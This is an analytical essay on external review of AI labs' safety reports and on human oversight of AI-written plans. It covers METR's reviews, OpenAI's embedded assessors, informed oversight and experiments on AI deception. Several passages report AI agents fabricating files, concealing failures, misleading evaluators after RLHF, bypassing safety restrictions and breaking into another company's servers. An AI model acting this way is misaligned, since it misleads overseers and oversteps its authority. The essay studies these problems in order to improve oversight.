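A second review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), showed a wider gap between the conclusion and the evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields such as AI, and was not very close to doing so. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

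The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 2% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. It had contacted those five, and said they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct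 the wording.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on alarming answers distorts a survey even if no one is pressured. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question, with two giving answers that were too alarming and two giving answers that were too reassuring. Checking only the alarming answers would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two.

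METR called the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. That kind of support is not available for an unreleased model.

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds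 that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the result for themselves.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

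Access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote publicly with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but as with Boeing's description of MCAS, the choice between them affects how worried a reader will be.

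### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and another outside evaluator.

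By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

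The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

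OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge between these accounts. Both could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. Either way, colleagues who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may become more guarded with evaluators, much as Boeing's authorised staff worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

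### What outside evaluators may see now

At OpenAI and Anthropic, outside evaluators get access by agreement with the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

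| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
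| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce accepts no payment and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

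Critics told NPR that the programme was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to make them deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

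Readers get some protection from a term that lets Transluce report which requests for access OpenAI declined and lets Apollo say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Readers can then treat a refusal with suspicion, but OpenAI may be protecting a trade secret, and they often won't be able to tell whether it is. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around because outsiders can't test those models.

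Evaluators also rely on the companies for future work. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the developers that have given it model access and usage credits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

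## An AI that designs the plan and describes it

People at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are accountable for the safety arguments about their models, and outsiders can ask these people questions. An AI system that proposes its own plan and also writes the plan description does both the engineer's job and the author's. Writers on AI have worried about this arrangement for nearly twenty years, and their argument grew out of a story about a wish.

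### From wishes to previews

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky.

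Yudkowsky argued that the request sounded safe because people never consider the plans they would hate most. In 2024 he added a note saying that the story was about how complicated human values are, and that he had never claimed an advanced AI would fail to understand them. An AI could know exactly what its users would object to and still choose a plan on other grounds.

An obvious remedy is to look at the plan first. If the pump had shown the user the explosion, he would have refused. Karnofsky (2012) proposed something similar for AI in general in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky, who was then co-leading the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps. It would calculate which action best served a goal, then summarise the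 calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the alternatives. It would not carry out any action. He saw no reason for such a "tool" to trick anyone, because it would not be told to maximise anything in the world at either step.

Yudkowsky replied that the summary hid much of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible sequences. A readable summary must omit nearly all of that, so something has to decide what to include. If the program selects explanations that make the user's beliefs accurate, it may choose a forecast that comes true only because the user believes it. Selecting explanations that lead to good results may instead produce a false one that makes the user act in the desired way.

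The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "genie" for an AI that carries out one command at a time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he discussed a genie with a preview, which would forecast the main results of a command and ask for confirmation before going ahead. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, covers the same kind of system on its page *Task-directed AGI*. One open problem it lists is how to explain things to programmers without "putting the programmers inside an argmax". An argmax picks the option that scores highest, and the worry is that the system will search for the explanation with the strongest effect on its readers. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that the AI must find a safe plan and the user must be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that it is safe.

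In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described the reviewer's side of this as the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes it with an agent A that produces an output y, whose true value to its overseer B is U(y). B can't observe that value directly, so she rewards A with B(y), her estimate of it. If A can't predict where her estimate will be wrong, then from A's standpoint earning a high reward is the same as producing something valuable, but an agent that can predict her errors can exploit them. This can happen even when B is more intelligent than A, as when a clever teacher gives top marks to an essay her student copied from a book she hasn't read.

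One idea was to have the agent explain each action, and to reward it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose a full explanation earns two points for being informative but reveals a defect that lowers the rating by five. The agent then scores three points higher by being vague. Raising the reward for a full explanation to six points would solve this case, but not one in which the defect lowers the rating by ten.

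Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) imagines an AI that runs the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. People can't follow the machinery's movements, so they look at the AI's prediction of what the security camera will show and approve any plan that ends with the diamond on screen. They would even approve a plan that let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. To predict the camera's picture correctly, the AI may have had to work out that the diamond would be gone. ARC called this latent knowledge and asked how to elicit it.

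ARC considered training a second program, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The trainers would use cases where they already knew the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases, one that translates what the AI has worked out and one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the trainers have no reliable answers for those cases. ARC considered a series of training methods and, for each one, described a situation in which the method could still produce the second kind of reporter. ARC was deliberately looking for worst cases, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would usually fail.

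### The argument in four premises

These writers were working on somewhat different problems, but much of what they said fits into one argument about review:

1. The AI system knows more than its reviewers about what the plan will do.
2. The reviewers judge the plan mainly from what the system supplies.
3. Some process selects both the plan and the plan description for the reviewers' approval.
4. The reviewers can't detect the effects of that selection or allow for them.

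If all four are true, approval is weak evidence that the plan is safe, though the plan may still be excellent. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often reviewers approve safe plans than unsafe ones. Suppose they would approve 95% of the safe plans that reach them and 90% of the unsafe ones. If they thought a plan had a 50% chance of being safe before they read the file, they should put it at about 51% after approving it.

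### How much more the AI knows

Yudkowsky made the most extreme case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argued that a powerful AI will consider options that people don't, and that the plans most worth asking for will depend on facts that people don't know. He compared the reviewers to someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner. Neither the drawings nor a complete evidence file would show that person why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered.

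Christiano called this view "wildly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). AI systems might understand much the same things as people, only slightly better, or they might even understand less and make up for it with speed. Much of their scientific knowledge might come from experiments and explicit reasoning that human scientists would recognise. Reviewers could then follow the AI's work much as they follow a colleague's.

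Yudkowsky claimed far more than the premise needs. An AI that has put the equivalent of years of work into a plan knows more about it than someone who reads the description in an afternoon, even if every fact involved is ordinary. But why the reviewers know less matters a great deal, because if they only lack time, they can bring in more people or take longer. More time would not have helped the reader of the air conditioner drawings, who lacked the knowledge to understand them.

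### What reviewers can find out for themselves

Reviewers mostly have to judge a plan from forecasts because it hasn't been carried out yet, whereas an inspector can test a finished bridge by driving a lorry onto it. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can tell from an AI's output alone whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences also depend on a world that nobody fully understands.

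Reviewers can supplement the output with their own forecasts, or carry out a small part of the plan and measure the result with instruments that the AI neither chose nor controls. Engineers caught Volkswagen with independent measurements. For the vault, reviewers could open the door after a trial run and look for the diamond. So the second premise is weakest for plans that people can easily try out, and strongest for those that take effect all at once or over decades.

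An AI could also help by consulting its user before and during a task. According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, this may make a task-based AI, or "genie", safer than a fully independent one. It works only if the AI recognises that a situation is ambiguous, so the applicant again influences what the reviewer hears about. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano objected that people will soon be unable to keep up if they have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, especially once they need AI advice to make those decisions and the advisers have to consult people too.

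### How choosing for approval favours hidden flaws

An AI system's plans can be selected for their ability to win approval even if nobody designed the system to deceive. This can happen while the system is running, if it compares many possible proposals and submits the one it expects reviewers to rate highest. It can also happen earlier, if developers train the system on ratings from human judges. People who rate answers make regular, predictable mistakes, as Yudkowsky noted, so a system that learns to earn high ratings will also learn what people wrongly rate highly.

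Suppose a town asks an AI how to keep its old bridge open for another twenty years. The AI has three plans and can describe each in full or in brief.

| Plan | Description | Reviewers' rating | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the worn joints | Full | 5 | 5 |
| Replace the worn joints | Brief | 6 | 5 |
| Ban heavy lorries | Full | 4 | 4 |
| Ban heavy lorries | Brief | 4 | 4 |
| Seal the piers with resin | Full | −3 | −3 |
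| Seal the piers with resin | Brief | 8 | −3 |

The full description of the resin says that it traps water, which will freeze and crack the piers in a hard winter. The brief one says, truthfully, that resin is cheap and quick to apply, and that it keeps out salt. A program that picks the highest rating will submit the resin with the brief description. It can do this without using the last column or aiming to mislead the town. If every plan had to include its full description, the same program would choose the joints, which are the best option.

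The danger grows with the number of plans the system considers. Suppose one plan in 100 has a serious hidden flaw, and each flaw comes from a shortcut that makes the plan look better than any sound one. The AI will then submit a flawed plan whenever there is one among those it considers. The chance of a flawed proposal is 1% if it considers one plan, about 10% if it considers ten, and 63% if it considers 100.

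Better reviewers help, but a longer search can cancel the improvement. If they catch nine in ten flawed plans, the chance that they approve one falls to about 10% when the AI considers 100 plans, but climbs back to 63% when it considers 1,000. Suppose the AI also writes ten descriptions of each plan, and each description of a flawed plan has an independent 10% chance of getting past the reviewers. About 65% of flawed plans would have at least one description that gets past them. If the AI can predict which one, the chance that reviewers approve a flawed plan when the AI considers 100 rises from 10% to 48%. In reality, reviewers who spot a flaw in one description will often spot it in another, so the increase would be smaller.

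All of this assumes that hidden flaws make plans more attractive. If they don't, the highest-rated of 100 plans is no more likely to be flawed than one picked at random. One reason to expect that they do is that precautions take time and money, so a plan without them looks better to anyone who doesn't notice they are missing. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues more broadly that if someone listed every possible plan for curing cancer in order of how likely it was to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources in ways that conflict with human values. This would be true even if an honest AI with no aims of its own had written the list. But a system that has learned from plans people wrote will start with a much narrower range of plans, and nobody knows how much of the danger this removes.

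In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky also claimed that an AI whose goals depend on its users will by default have a reason to influence them. For example, an AI that follows instructions can expect to succeed more often if its users give it easier ones. This requires the system to think about its users and plan around them, which the program with the bridge table never did.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed selection for approval on Arbital. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that looked for proposals Christiano would approve might find a fatal one that he would approve by mistake. Christiano had in mind an AI that predicts what its user would tell it to do and then does it. He expected such a system to make mistakes, but mostly harmless ones, since it takes only a crude understanding of people to know that they don't want to die. He accepted that something might go wrong if a process optimised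 plans to avoid looking objectionable, but thought such optimisation "should never ever happen". They largely agreed about what selection would do, but disagreed about whether designers could keep it out of the system.

Designers have some ways to limit it. They could let one system choose the plan and reward another for describing it accurately, using past plans whose results people already know. They could also tell the AI to stop at a plan that is good enough, which Arbital calls mild optimization. If half of all plans meet a fixed standard, including every flawed one, a random choice among them is flawed 2% of the time, whether the AI considers 100 plans or a million. The town would give up some quality, because it would no longer get the best of the sound plans either.

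### Whether checking is easier than devising

A reviewer who could reliably spot bad plans wouldn't need to care how the AI chose its plans. Christiano thinks such reliable review is more realistic than Yudkowsky does, because in practical research and development he considers verification "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

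Yudkowsky thinks the plans that matter most are exceptions. In the MIRI list he argued that if people can work out all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in the plan's field. He concluded that no plan could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, expects that people who hand safety research to AI systems will be satisfied with work that is poor in ways that turn out to matter. He draws this from the objects in his house. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, his fridge or his flip-flops, and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find it bad in some way he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

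He conceded that testing this claim about household goods would take a lot of effort. One reader reported the opposite experience, that when he learns more about a popular product he mostly discovers clever features. The reader also pointed out that a buyer just wants a fridge that makes life better, and a fridge can do that even if an expert could improve it. That reasoning is fair for fridges, but it's less reassuring for a plan in which one overlooked flaw could outweigh every benefit.

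The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Christiano claims that checking a plan is easier than devising it, which can be true even if checking is very hard. Finding a fault in an airliner is easier than designing the airliner, but the FAA still missed the faults in MCAS. A reviewer needs to know whether she can check the plan well enough, however hard it was to devise.

Checking is also harder when the author may be working against the checker, because the author has to hide only one flaw and the reviewer has to look everywhere for it. In an extreme example from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. A reviewer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program she can't follow and asking for a simpler one. She could treat plans the same way, but she would lose some good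 plans that are hard to explain, and a clever author could still hide a trick in a plan that looked simple.

The reviewer also doesn't have to find every flaw herself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding bugs in large codebases, but can much more easily judge whether something is a bug once another AI has pointed to it. The human cases support him. Researchers who reopened the raw data from the chlorpyrifos study found a change in the brain that the laboratory's summary had left out. And a person without an engineering degree can see the danger of letting a single sensor's reading push an airliner's nose down, once it is pointed out.

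But these flaws went unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, for years, even though they were easy to recognise once someone described them. One Boeing engineer did ask about the sensor, and his colleagues talked him out of his concern. So even if Leike is right, a reviewer still depends on someone who can find the flaw and has a reason to report it to her. Another AI could do this, unless it shares the first one's blind spots. Yudkowsky also warned that sufficiently advanced AI systems might cooperate with each other against the reviewers, though far less capable systems could still overlook the same bug.

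### Companies and AI systems as applicants

Companies that mislead a reviewer risk punishment. Boeing paid billions of dollars, and a jury convicted three executives of Industrial Bio-Test. An AI system has no money or freedom to lose. Courts can hold its developer or user responsible, which gives those parties a reason to check the AI's work, but the risk of liability changes what the AI does only if they act on it. An AI's signed statement that the list of tests is complete would mean little unless somebody were penalized for omissions.

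Companies also employ people who may object, as one did at AveXis, but an AI that works alone has no colleagues to do this. A developer could give other AI systems, or other copies of the same one, access to the work and a private way to contact the reviewer. These systems would have no salaries to protect, unlike the Boeing staff who worried about reporting that they had been pressured. But copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes, and whoever trains them can make them less inclined to complain.

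Much of what we know about the human cases comes from documents that the companies never expected outsiders to read, such as Boeing's record of the 2013 discussion about what to call MCAS, Merck's internal memo on the Vioxx deaths and Monsanto's emails. Investigators usually got them years later. A developer can record everything an AI system writes and every program it runs, and let reviewers read the record before they decide. That is an advantage, but the record may contain nothing incriminating. If an AI gives brief descriptions because raters preferred them during training, it may never have considered that reason, and the record would show only that it wrote a brief description.

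In other respects an AI is much easier to investigate than a company. A reviewer can put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, changing one detail each time, whereas a human witness would remember the earlier questions. She can tell some of the copies that a rival wrote the plan and ask what is wrong with it. She learns more from conflicting answers than from consistent ones, because a system trained to win approval might give the same reassuring answer every time. Yudkowsky argued that an AI aware enough of its situation could choose everything it shows people in order to deceive them, even about how capable it is.

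A reviewer can also plant flaws in a hundred plans, give the plans to an AI and count how many of the flaws it reports. Nobody could have asked Boeing to certify a second airliner with a known defect to see whether the defect appeared in the file. The AI's score is useful as long as it describes plans the same way outside the test, and Volkswagen's cars showed that this assumption can fail badly.

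Developers can also retrain an AI that leaves things out of its descriptions. If they penalise every omission that reviewers catch, the AI may leave out less, or it may leave out only things that reviewers don't notice. Yudkowsky observed that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts has both effects, producing some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Developers could tell which effect they got by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure the result.

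Researchers can study an AI system's internal workings, whereas regulators had no such access to the thinking of Boeing's engineers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody had any idea what was going on inside these systems, and that pretty graphs wouldn't reveal whether one was planning to kill us. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about this research and knew little about it. Even partial success in the research might help a reviewer, for example by showing that an AI had considered frost damage to the piers before writing a description that left it out.

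Most of these methods need access that only the developer can give. The developer often wants the AI's work approved too, because it is selling the AI. A reviewer may therefore have to ask one applicant, the developer, for permission to investigate another, the AI, as OpenAI's terms for its outside assessors illustrate.

### When the AI does not know the danger

Boeing misjudged the danger of MCAS, and an AI could misjudge its own plan in the same way. Even a perfect version of ARC's reporter would not reveal the mistake, because it would accurately translate what the AI had worked out and answer that the plan was safe.

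Searching through many plans makes such mistakes more likely to reach the reviewers. An AI whose only goal is the best result for the town will choose the plan with the best forecast, and a flaw it fails to foresee won't lower that forecast. In effect the AI is the first reviewer, so the earlier arithmetic applies to it. If one plan in 1,000 has an attractive flaw that the AI can't see, and it considers 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that it will recommend a flawed one, even if it has no incentive to please the reviewers.

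Here the argument about approval becomes an ordinary one about error, which has more familiar remedies. Karnofsky thought that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was objecting to the idea that an all-powerful AI could be switched on once experts had proved it safe on paper, but the point applies just as well to bridges. The town could seal one pier and leave it through a winter before doing the rest.

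Such a trial is more useful if the AI first predicts the result precisely enough to be proved wrong. If it forecasts no new cracks by April and the town finds six, the reviewers know they can't trust its forecasts about resin, without having to work out whether it was mistaken or hiding something.

They could also ask for every doubt that the AI raised and then dismissed. An outsider who read the Boeing engineers' exchange about repeated activation might have questioned their conclusion. An AI can easily produce such a list, but it may be thousands of pages long, and somebody would have to decide which doubts to put first.

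## What experiments show about reviewing an AI's account of its work

Researchers have tested how well people judge what an AI system tells them, mostly with exam questions, short programs and office tasks rather than engineering plans. The results bear on two premises of the argument about AI plans: that some process selects descriptions that reviewers are likely to approve, and that reviewers can't detect this selection or correct for it.

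### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

The team used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve set problems. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the model's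 training.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

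Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, although the models were barely more accurate. In the second row, the readers did worse than a coin toss.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics or with passages picked from the text, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves partway through. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but was easier to recognize as wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

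The programming result is less surprising, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They used these tests, which resembled the ones students had written in a pilot study, because they had no large collection of human ratings for programs. The results on questions are harder to dismiss, because one of the two rewards came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers and whose ratings developers widely used. When the team rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

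These models were small and are now old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The evaluators also had only minutes, but many people who approve an AI's work today don't spend much longer on it.

The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. This approach did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead without being intentionally trained to. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail when the deception is an unintended result of training.

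### Readers who expect the AI to be right

A reviewer who has found an AI reliable has good reason to trust it, which makes its occasional mistakes harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people discussed hard two-choice questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half the participants began by reading the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

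A reviewer can catch more of a model's mistakes without scoring higher overall, because they may also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who always agrees with it also gets 75 right, while someone who catches ten of its 25 mistakes but rejects 11 of its correct answers gets 74. Both kinds of error count equally in a quiz, but in a safety review, approving a dangerous plan may do far more harm than delaying a good one. Arguments for both sides could therefore be worth having even if they don't improve the total score.

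In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also got GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from participants using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy helps less as models can correctly answer more of the questions their reviewers can, and it gives reviewers no way to recognise mistakes outside their own knowledge.

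### Developers who rely on the plan

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, wears down the skills that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and if developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the agents will produce more such plans. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it, but two of the studies they cite provide evidence about parts of it.

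For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. They found that developers often treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for the work that followed. The developers put a lot of effort into the plan but rarely watched the agent carry it out, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

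Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can miss the same problem.

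These shortcuts save a lot of time, and most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, which limited the damage a mistake could do. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, approved every line individually. But a plan is a good guide only if the agent follows it. The FAA's training group judged MCAS from a description that had been accurate in 2015 but by then no longer matched the design. The misleading programs in Wen's experiment show how a reviewer can be fooled by relying on tests when the code is too tangled to read.

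Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi is an author of both papers. Also, interviews show only how people say they review an agent's work. Measuring how often the work departs from the plan requires a record of what the agent did.

### Comparing an agent's report with what it did

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a file that wouldn't open or a document that didn't exist. They called a report deceptive if it made the task look more successful than the record showed, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

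When agents could not open a file they needed, they answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. When asked to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they made one up and saved it as if it were genuine in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did this, but in a similar task without a download tool, it failed to report the problem 72.5% of the time.

Many tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as a choice between listed options, which left no obvious place to report a failure. Removing this requirement reduced the share of answers that hid a problem from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still hid problems in 25% to 50% of cases. A reviewer who sends an AI a form should at least include a box for "could not do this".

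Some newer models do much better. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks with added pressure, such as an order from someone in authority, a threat to the agent's future use, or a damaged file. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the email containing the return label to a friend. The label was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it to the friend, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

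An AI judge compared each report with the record. It found no deceptive reports among 472 from Claude Opus 5, and rates of 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Five other models had rates between 6% and 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 24.8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is less certain because the judge reached no usable verdict on 15% of that model's runs. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested, and it called 16.5% of its own reports deceptive. It voted three times on each run, which reduces random errors but not mistakes it makes every time.

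The judge could classify 414 of the deceptive reports. In 343 of them, the agent said something false. In 69 it left out something it knew and should have reported, and it used evasive wording in only two. In the Boeing case, by contrast, most of what the FAA received was true. But false statements are the easiest deception to find, because the record contradicts them. To find an omission, the judge has to decide what the report should have contained, so it may have missed more of those. A description like Boeing's, which was accurate but drew attention away from what was new, would be harder still to classify.

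Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely comparing agents' summaries with the raw record. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its human reviewer catches them, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of threats. Developers can also test the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted.

A record of past actions can settle whether an agent sent the right label. It can't settle whether a plan will work.

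### What Anthropic reported about its own model

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and known problems. In June 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic drew on 886 sessions of internal use and described six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort, presenting guesses as facts, and bypassing safety restrictions. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for engineers, reported that the model gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases on one test, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's launch announcement said that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

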